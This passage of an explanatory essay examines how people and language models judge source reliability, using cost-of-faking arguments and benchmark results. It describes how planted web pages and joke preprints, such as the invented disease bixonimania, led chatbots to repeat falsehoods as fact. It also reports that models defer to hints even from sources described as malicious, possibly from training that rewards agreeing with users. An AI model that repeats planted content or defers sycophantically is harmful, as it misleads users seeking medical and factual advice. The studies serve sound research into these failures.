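According to the theory, the score should be close to 0 if x entails y and usually higher if it does not. On four large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, however, the entailed pairs tended to have the higher scores. The best simple criterion was therefore the reverse of the predicted one. It distinguished entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, though far from perfectly, and it generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text.

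The results were similar without contradictory pairs, so those pairs did not explain the reversal. The researchers also let a statistical procedure choose how to weight the four probabilities, and its weights mostly pointed in the reversed direction too. However, the original criterion worked better on pairs that depended on "and" or "or", and on most pairs about numbers.

Researchers looked for sentences in real texts that followed logically from the five sentences before them. On conservative assumptions, writers who behaved as the theory describes would produce such a sentence at most once in about 22,000 times. The researchers found them about once in 400 sentences on Wikipedia, once in 200 in restaurant and business reviews, and once in 50 in a collection of news articles. About 44% were repetitions. For example, an angry reviewer who had found a lemon in a beer added that it was not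 an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One Wikipedia article gave reasons why an extinct animal could not belong to one group, then stated that it very likely belonged to another.

Authors might repeat themselves in case the reader missed something the first time. If that fully explained the reversal, repeating the first sentence several times before applying the test should restore the predicted direction, because even a careless reader would have taken it in. When the researchers tried this, the reversed criterion worked even better than before. They think a more promising answer is that authors are explaining their reasoning. A conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, so authors may be more likely to write it after them even though it strictly adds nothing. This account is incomplete, because it does not explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.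 Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused some of the reversal.

The models' probabilities contained information about entailment, but someone who trusted the theory's account of why people write would have drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion from it. Readers can make a similar mistake with a warning or a denial. A press release may end with "the water is safe to drink" to answer a rumour, or only to sum up three paragraphs of test results.

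## Checking whether the cues have been faked

Authors know about these cues too. Monks who forged papal bulls copied the form of real ones, and someone who invents a medical finding today can copy the form of a medical paper. Before relying on a feature that true texts usually have, a reader needs to ask how hard that feature is to fake.

Suppose a professional style appears in 90% of true texts and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Then a program becomes available that writes in this style at almost no cost, and the style spreads to 80% of false texts. The ratio drops to 90/80, or 1.125. The table is for a reader who starts out thinking a text is 50% likely to be true.

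| What the reader sees | Share of true texts | Share of false texts | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the text is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional style, before the program | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Professional style, after the program | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Amateurish style, before the program | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Amateurish style, after the program | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |

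True texts are the same in both periods, so someone who studied only reliable texts would never notice that the cue had stopped working. An amateurish style is now more informative than a professional one, because it is still twice as common among false texts as among true ones. If 95% of false texts had a professional style, that ratio would reverse, and an amateurish style would be twice as common among true texts.

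### What makes a cue expensive to fake

A cue remains useful if it takes more money or effort to produce for a false text than for a true one. Suppose one company makes good kettles, another makes bad ones, and each considers printing "money back if it breaks" on the box. A refund costs the company $40. If 2% of the good kettles break and 60% of the bad ones do, the promise costs an average of 80 cents per good kettle and $24 per bad one. If the promise lets either company charge $10 more, the maker of good kettles gains $9.20 on each and the maker of bad ones loses $14. Only the first has a reason to print it, so buyers can learn something from the box. But if the maker of bad kettles plans to vanish before they break, the promise costs it nothing, and buyers can no longer use the promise to tell the kettles apart.

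Unlike a guarantee, a glossy brochure costs the same to print whether its contents are true or false. Good prose is more like the brochure. It probably worked as a cue because writing it took years of training, and many people with that training worked for publishers, hospitals and universities that checked what they wrote. A program that produces good prose without the training or the checking breaks the connection between good prose and truth.

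When cues are easy to imitate, combinations of them also become weaker evidence. Suppose a professional style, a list of references and a table of statistics each appear in 90% of true texts and 30% of false ones, independently of one another. All three together are then 27 times as common in true texts as in false ones. Now suppose half of all false texts instead come from a program that always supplies all three. That ratio falls to about 1.4, barely above the new ratio for any one cue alone.

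Faking a source for an AI system to find may not require a program. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him saying that the article took 20 minutes to write and that every word was a lie. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story as fact within 24 hours.

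Companies do the same for profit. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, relied about 44% of the time on a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Readers can allow for the company's motive when they see such a list on its website, but they may not be able to if a chatbot repeats the ranking without naming the source.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried and failed to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks his claim won because it had appeared in more places, including the BBC article in which he admitted it was false.

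### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, faked the cues of academic work to show students how an invented word could end up in a chatbot's medical advice. She had been teaching them where language models get their training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she made up a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to rank both highly as sources.

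Her team named the disease bixonimania. It supposedly came from the blue light of screens and gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. The name was a clue that the disease was fake, since doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. The team spread the word through blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post asks how many people suffer from bixonimania |
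| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that mentions the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

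The lead author of both preprints was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "lying loser". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports, citing Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, that at least one of the papers stated "This entire paper is made up". The papers also thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and Professor Ross Geller from the sitcom *Friends*.

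The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial with "fifty made-up individuals" in the group exposed to blue light. Its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Other mistakes take some knowledge to spot. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The paper sorts patients into Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI. Two of its references are supposedly 2023 articles with "Bixonimania" in their titles, although the team did not release the word until March 2024.

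Otherwise the paper looks ordinary, with p-values, a table of patients' ages, a statement of ethical approval and a section on its limitations. These take an honest researcher months of work, but someone who invents the results can type them in an afternoon. References were once a little harder to fake, because the faker had to find real articles or make up convincing ones. Osmanovic Thunström says that reports of fake references in academic papers have become far more common, and thinks this suggests that researchers rely on AI without reading the sources. Some of the increase could come from people looking harder for fake references.

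Most of the jokes, including the reference to Sideshow Bob, are also missing from the abstracts, so a search tool or a hurried doctor that reads only those would miss them. The abstract of the first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), has only one clue of this kind, the same wrong wavelengths for blue light. It reports that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a computer can detect it from photographs with 92% accuracy. The abstract of the second repeats the wavelengths and adds the invented skin types.

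### What the chatbots learned and what they looked up

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, and others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time at a screen.

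She attributes the result mainly to training. Most language models learn from Common Crawl, a non-profit's huge collection of web pages, so anything posted publicly can end up in a model. But she also mentions that chatbots search the internet, and the dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from search. Developers collect most of a model's training text months before they release it, but these chatbots were describing the disease within about six weeks of the first blog post. They could have found the post much faster by searching.

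The dates also cast doubt on how much the academic disguise contributed. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so a chatbot that answered earlier that month could have found only the blog posts. Copilot might not have needed even those, because a model that accepts the assumption in a question can call any unfamiliar disease rare and intriguing. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had found the team's text, provided the question didn't mention blue light first.

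By 2026, newer models could have learned about bixonimania in training as well as through search. Asking the same model with its search tool switched off, or a model whose training text ended before March 2024, would help separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because a search engine can drop a false page as soon as someone reports it, but deleting the page doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

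Several AI systems corrected their answers after *Nature*'s report. Anyone who searches for bixonimania now finds articles exposing it, so the corrections do not show that the systems had become better at spotting fakes.

### The researchers who cited it

Human readers missed the jokes too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients at a hospital in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. Patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time, about 6.6 hours a day in the severe group and 3.1 in the mild group. In discussing this result, the article calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites one of the preprints.

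The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the article, and Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made language models more confident about the invented disease. The article should not have had this effect, because it only repeated the preprint. Like the websites that copied one press release, it added no new evidence.

The mistake is understandable because the sentence was a passing remark that fitted the authors' own data, and neither they nor the journal's reviewers had much reason to look it up. Incidental remarks are good evidence when their author has seen the thing described, as the merchant had seen his bridge, but Banchhor and colleagues report no cases of bixonimania. The journal eventually retracted the whole article. Eleven days later, citing fabricated content, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), which had been online for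 nearly two years.

### False advice in hospital notes

The bixonimania experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots would have accepted the same claims in a less respectable format. A 2026 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* is more useful here. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, it gave 20 language models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. Some models were general-purpose and others were specially trained in medicine.

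HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* lists three formats for the false information: social media and forum discussions, real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. The researchers presented each item once in neutral words and ten times more, each with a different logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope. They recorded whether the model accepted the false claim and whether it noticed the fallacy. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a discharge note that told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk".

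AI models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than on social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). This suggests that the models used the format as a cue and that it misled them. Larger models tended to be harder to fool, though there were exceptions.

Appearing in a hospital note could still be a good cue that a recommendation is sound. If 99% of the recommendations in real discharge notes are sound, compared with 60% of those on social media, a model that trusted the notes more would usually be right. But the researchers put a false recommendation in every note, so each prompt was one of the rare cases in which the cue fails. The result shows what can happen when a doctor makes a mistake or someone tampers with a record, but not how often trusting hospital notes misleads a model in ordinary use.

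The two formats also contained different claims. The false claims on social media were ones that people had been discussing, and a model may have seen many of them refuted in training. The researchers made up the recommendations in the discharge notes, and each one appeared among accurate details about a real patient. Some of the difference could therefore come from the claims or their surroundings. Putting the same sentence in both formats would isolate the effect of the source, as some of the benchmark tests in the next section do.

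Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, argues in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that medical AI needs built-in safeguards that check claims before presenting them as fact. Such checks make sense where someone could fake the format. Copying the layout of a discharge note takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the result of checking whether cold milk helps a bleeding oesophagus.

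### Jokes without their labels

Readers can also lose a cue that nobody has tried to fake. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. One suggested eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* traced the advice to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Another recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* traced that advice to an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit.

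Google explained the errors in its post *AI Overviews*. It built the summaries to show information backed up by top search results, so they do not rely only on what the model learned in training. Before the episode, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly anyone had written seriously about the question. Google calls this lack of serious writing a "data void". The satirical article was one of the few pages on the subject, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its website.

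Readers of *The Onion* know from the newspaper's name that its articles are satire. On the software company's website, the article lacked that cue, and its new surroundings suggested expert knowledge of rocks. It still advised people to eat them, which should have been enough to alert a reader who knows that rocks damage teeth. The glue joke kept more of its original context, since it was still on a forum where people often joke. But people also post good advice from experience on forums, so appearing on one is weak evidence either way.

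Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less satire, and less use of forum posts where they could mislead. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports an analysis by *The New York Times* and the AI company Oumi, in which the summaries correctly answered 91% of the questions in a standard factual test in February 2026, up from 85% in October 2025.

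The answers also became harder to check. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports from the same analysis that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% when it used Gemini 3. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources. Facebook was a source for 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for a correct answer. If 91% of all answers are correct, a link to Facebook lowers the probability that a particular answer is correct only to about 88%.

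A standard factual test mostly covers questions that nobody is trying to manipulate, so the improvement is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate fakes. Germain's article fooled Google in the same month that the summaries scored 91%. Google has since added attempts to manipulate AI answers to its spam policy, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, though the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced.

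### Leaving the page

If an author can fake everything on a page, a reader can look for evidence the author doesn't control. Professional fact-checkers do this by lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page after a quick look and opening new tabs to find out who is behind the page.

The best-known evidence for the method comes from *Reading Less and Learning More* (2017). Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and search for information on social and political questions. The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on a site to decide whether to trust it, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

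One task involved the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the two groups' websites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and several concluded that the breakaway group was more reputable.

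Source criticism is the historians' profession, and MiddleWeb suggests that this is why they did badly. Editors and reviewers keep some control over citations in scholarly publishing, so footnotes are a fairly good cue there, but nobody has to check the footnotes on a website. The historians applied the likelihood ratio for footnotes in scholarly work to websites, where it was much lower.

Fact-checkers also practise "click restraint", which means reading a page of search results before choosing one to open. The top result may rank first because its owner worked hard to get it there.

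Lateral reading works because it is harder to control what other people publish than to improve one's own website. Suppose 90% of reputable organisations and 80% of disreputable ones have a professional website, as with the texts at the start of this section, and independent sources describe 70% of the reputable organisations as reliable but only 5% of the others. The ratio is 1.125 for a professional website and 14 for an outside description. A reader who starts out 50% confident that an organisation is reputable reaches 53% after seeing its professional website, and 94% if a few minutes of searching elsewhere also finds independent sources that describe it as reliable.

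People can learn the technique at school. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested it in a city school district, where high school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a compulsory government course. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes without them. The researchers did not assign classes at random, so differences between the teachers could explain part of the gain. The trial also took place before chatbots were in wide use.

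People who use chatbots can easily believe they have read laterally when they haven't. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a company is trustworthy has left the company's website, but the answer may still come from the company's blog. Germain notes that people seldom open the links under an AI answer, and that Google now sends as much as 70% less traffic to other websites for some kinds of search.

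A search for the claim can fail in the same way. By the end of 2024, a doctor who looked up bixonimania could have found blog posts, two preprints and an article in a peer-reviewed journal, all of which traced back to one team in Gothenburg. Looking up the people behind the claim would have worked better, because the second preprint lists its authors' employer as Austeria Horizon University, which does not exist.

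## Testing whether a language model uses these cues when it reads

A good test of whether a model uses a cue keeps the claim the same and changes only the source, the genre or the author's motive. The study of false advice in hospital notes did not isolate the cue in this way. A good test also uses invented facts or unfamiliar questions, so that the model can't recall the answer from training. An invented disease like bixonimania would have been suitable before anyone published it.

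Suppose a tester makes up a hotel and asks a model how likely it is to be more than a hundred years old, and the model answers 25%. The tester then adds an encyclopedia entry that gives the hotel's age as over a hundred, and the answer rises to 90%. In a separate conversation, the same sentence in an advertisement raises it only to 50%. The odds began at 1 to 3 and ended at 9 to 1 for the encyclopedia and 1 to 1 for the advertisement. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the likelihood ratio the model assigned to each source, which is 27 for the encyclopedia and 3 for the advertisement.

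If the two ratios had been equal, the model might have rated the advertisement as reliable as the encyclopedia, or it might have rated the advertisement lower and repeated the claim anyway. A tester can find out which by also asking the model to rate each source. A model that misjudges sources needs better information about them, while one that rates them correctly but doesn't act on the ratings may only need a different prompt.

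### Encyclopedias against fan fiction

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured what they call media literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of two encyclopedias, a newspaper, two internet forums, a fan-fiction site and an unsigned conspiratorial rant. Each document came with a matching web address or, for the rant, an unknown source. In one pair, the encyclopedia entry lists a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

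The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should choose the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary from both kinds of document and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. Every prompt includes irrelevant web pages and a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if there was one, was in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

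| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" if fan fiction is the only source | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose the encyclopedia's answer | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Keep the fan fiction's facts out of a summary | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

All the models in the table except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They did much better than GPT-4o when two documents disagreed, but o3 and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o on the other tasks. When the only source was untrustworthy, every model Ahdritz and Kleiman tested had an error rate above 35%. Size made little difference within a family of models. The largest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, was hardly better than one with 4 billion.

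The near-total failure on the first task is less serious than it looks, because the task measures whether models follow an instruction as much as how well they judge sources. For someone who has to guess the institute's budget from the story alone, $9.5 billion is the best guess, since the story's author may have looked it up. The models' mistake was to give that figure after the prompt had told them to abstain without a reliable source. Choosing between two documents tests judgement better, because a model that ignored the difference between them would be wrong about half the time.

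Ahdritz and Kleiman also found direct evidence that models failed to act on what they had noticed. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan-fiction document was creative writing and needed caution, but its summary still mentioned a Climate Resilience Grant Program that appeared only in that story. In a version with real news articles, the researchers paired Reuters reports with reports from unreliable websites and inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini sometimes answered "I don't know" even though it explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

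Each document's style and web address changed together, so the results don't show which one the models relied on. This matters for detecting fakes because anyone can copy an encyclopedia's style, but publishing at its address is much harder.

### Real news sites and wrong numbers

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, kept the style constant and changed only the name of the source. Their test, Learn2Discern, uses 132 real news sites, divided equally among the six combinations of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini, Mixtral and Qwen.

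In each trial, the model first answers a question that has a numerical answer, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. The tester then states that a particular site gave another answer and asks what the model thinks now. The site's supposed answer is the truth multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. With P₁ for the model's first answer, P₂ for its second, C for the site's claim and T for the truth, the main quantities are:

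update = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Suppose a model first estimates that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. A claim of 53 has an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3, because it is closer to the truth than the model's estimate. A claim of 40 has an improvement of 4 − 14 = −10.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between a model's updates and the reliability of the sites. It is 1 if more reliable sites always produce larger updates and 0 if there is no relationship. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between updates and improvements. A third measure is how often a model keeps a correct first answer when the site contradicts it.

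| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model's source discernment was above 0.06. Overall, updates correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). Newer models were better at rejecting false claims, but they made no better use of the source, so the improvement apparently came from knowing more about the subject.

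One of the prompts asked the model to rate the site's reliability before answering again, and told it to change its answer more for reliable sites. This improved source discernment, but only to 0.089. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, and their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. Source discernment would therefore have risen to about 0.41 if the models had followed their own ratings perfectly, or to about 0.46 if their ratings had been perfect and they had followed them no more closely than they did.

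The 0.46 may overstate how much the models relied on the site's name, though, because they saw the claim before they rated the site. A ridiculous number in the claim could make a model both rate the site lower and keep its own answer, even if it ignored the site's name.

The scores are also low partly because the size of an update depends heavily on the question. A country's population leaves room for a far larger change than the number of legs on a spider. To control for this, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same claim. The more reliable site produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But this measure counts ties as half, and models left their answers unchanged in 48% of all trials, which pulls the figure towards 50%.

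The researchers tested whether the models discounted every site because the user was their only source for what it had reported. They presented the claim to GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini as something the model had found and verified in a web search. Source discernment did not rise significantly for either model.

Another prompt, which told the models to treat the task as a Bayesian update, also improved source discernment. But it led them to change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones.

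### Advisers with something to gain

Models may handle a source's motive better than its reputation. In the experiment with blue and yellow circles, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred spied answers to advice. Wu and colleagues also found that both models discounted the other player's number more when the two players were competing, and did so more strongly than people did. But the models became easier to sway when they wrote out their reasoning. In three of the four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, about twice as far as people did.

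Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines from the experiments on paid advice. Each model rated how much it trusted the adviser, how attractive the bonus was and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers put the trust and bonus ratings into Oktar's rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the ratings of the option. This tests whether a language model uses its own judgement of the adviser, whatever that judgement is, when it rates the option.

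| Models | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| o1, o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 |
| Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 0.29 to 0.61 |

Reasoning models did worse here, although they had been the best at choosing between an encyclopedia and fan fiction. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. The reasoning models' figures are less certain because the researchers ran these models only ten times in each condition to save money.

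In a more realistic test, where nobody stated the payment, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations with the rational model now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives". The correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31. GPT-4o had the largest gain, from −0.01 to 0.31 in one condition. Even with this prompt, the models generally did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details in the advertisements distracted them.

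A careful reader's ratings might also have correlated weakly with the rational model's on this task. Every YouTube channel had a sponsor, so motives varied less than in the stories, and a reader could reasonably have based the rating mostly on the advertisement's information about the product, which the rational model leaves out. The drop from about 0.9 to below 0.2 is evidence that language models are less sensitive to motives in realistic texts, but it probably exaggerates the difference.

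### Sources with a stated accuracy

Testers can state a source's reliability in the prompt instead of measuring it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question first without a hint, then with a sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to a source. Their main measure is the share of a model's initially correct answers that it changed to the suggested wrong one.

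The models switched 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a subject expert, and 12.5% of the time when it attributed the answer to most people who saw the question. The researchers also tried sources that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
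| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the source's stated accuracy, while GPT and Qwen almost ignored it. A source that is right 90% of the time deserves more attention than one that is right 20% of the time, so GPT's low switching rates are not simply good resistance to misinformation. The study doesn't report how often the models would have switched to the same wrong answer after an irrelevant sentence, so some of GPT's switches may be ordinary inconsistency. All four models answered without extended reasoning.

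Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models' responses with the exact Bayesian answer. They used four-choice questions and asked each one hundreds of times to estimate the probability of every answer with and without a hint. If a source is right with probability r and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong answers, the likelihood ratio for the answer it names is:

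r / ( (1 − r)/3 ) = 3r/(1 − r)

A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its ratio is 1. At 95% the ratio is 57. At 5% it is about 0.16, so a hint from that source should make the named answer less likely. At 0% the hint should rule the answer out.

The two models in this part of the study, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the named answer at every stated accuracy, including 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the named answer by 361, but on average it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

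Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to a professor, a friend and a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. A third model, SmolLM3, concluded in one piece of written reasoning that the user was probably no expert "but their dog is". A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the named answer by about half for both Qwen and Gemma. The models did move away from an answer when a professor directly ruled it out, so they could follow a plain denial. They failed when they had to infer that a hint counted against the answer it named.

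The researchers suggest that this habit could come from training that rewards a model for agreeing with users. They showed that rewarding a small artificial model for agreeing with every source makes it follow even a source that supplies no information. They don't claim that Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit this way. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

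### Whether following a bad source is an error

Ravikiran and Vohra point out that describing a source as 90% reliable gives a model potential evidence. The testers knew every suggested answer was wrong, but the models didn't have that information.

A simple rule shows when switching is reasonable. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability p and spreads the rest evenly over the other options, and a source with accuracy r names one of those options. If the source's errors are also spread evenly, the odds of the source's answer against the model's own are:

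( (1 − p) × r ) / ( p × (1 − r) )

The source's answer is more likely to be right whenever r is greater than p, so a model should switch to the answer of a 90% reliable source if it is less than 90% sure of its own. The four models had answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without a hint, so they had reason to be unsure, and many of Gemma's switches may have been sensible. Nobody measured how confident the models were on each question, so we don't know exactly how many were. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, because it abandoned 27% of its correct answers for those of a source that is right 20% of the time. Switching to such a source makes sense only if a model is less than 20% sure of the answer it has just given.

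A model may also doubt the tester's statement that a source is always wrong, since a user might have written it carelessly or as a joke. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the statement is true, and that otherwise the source is right 70% of the time. If a given answer is right, the chance that the source names it is half of 0 plus half of 70%, or 35%. If the answer is wrong, the chance is half of a third plus half of 10%, or about 21.7%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so this reader should move slightly towards a hint from a source described as always wrong.

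This kind of doubt is testable because it should weaken the effect of every description. The same reader's odds would be about 8 times as high after a hint from a "95% accurate" source as after one from a "5% accurate" source, compared with 361 times for a reader who fully believed the descriptions. Qwen's ratio of 4.3 is not far from 8. To match Gemma's 1.5, the reader would have to give the descriptions only about a 10% chance of being true, so Gemma's response looks more like neglect of the descriptions than reasonable doubt.

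A tester can reduce the problem by showing the model a source's record and letting it judge how accurate the source is. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of two villagers' forecasts of whether a river would rise or fall to a certain level, along with what happened. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. A reader who relied only on these rates and took them at face value would give a new forecast from the more accurate villager a 90% chance of being right and one from the other a 50% chance, a difference of 40 points. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5 27B. All six used the record, and at least one gave it close to full weight.

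Guan then had the villagers explain local events, such as a fever that returned every summer. Five of the six models gave more credence to a natural explanation, such as the goat pens, if the better forecaster supported it. His support barely raised their credence that spirits had caused the fever. For four of those five models, this difference persisted when the prompt described a village where everyone took spirits to be real, so it may not have arisen only because the models already considered spirits nearly impossible.

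This may be a sensible limit. Someone who predicts rivers well may not be an authority on spirits, or even on fevers. Another of Guan's experiments shows how much models match the speaker to the subject. People found obscure New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, while the models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age words with physics vocabulary, most of the models preferred the physicist, although the new statements were just as meaningless.

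### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. The newest appear in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), which tested whether models treat information given as fact differently from information that someone is reported to have said. Each item describes a scene and asks for the likelihood of a further statement about it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas make it likely that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. The prompt introduces the extra information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

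The table shows how far the models' estimates moved in the expected direction, averaged over information that should raise the probability and information that should lower it.

| Model | Presented as learned | Presented as hearsay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 points | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 3.1 |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high reasoning effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 4.1 |
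| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 0.9 |

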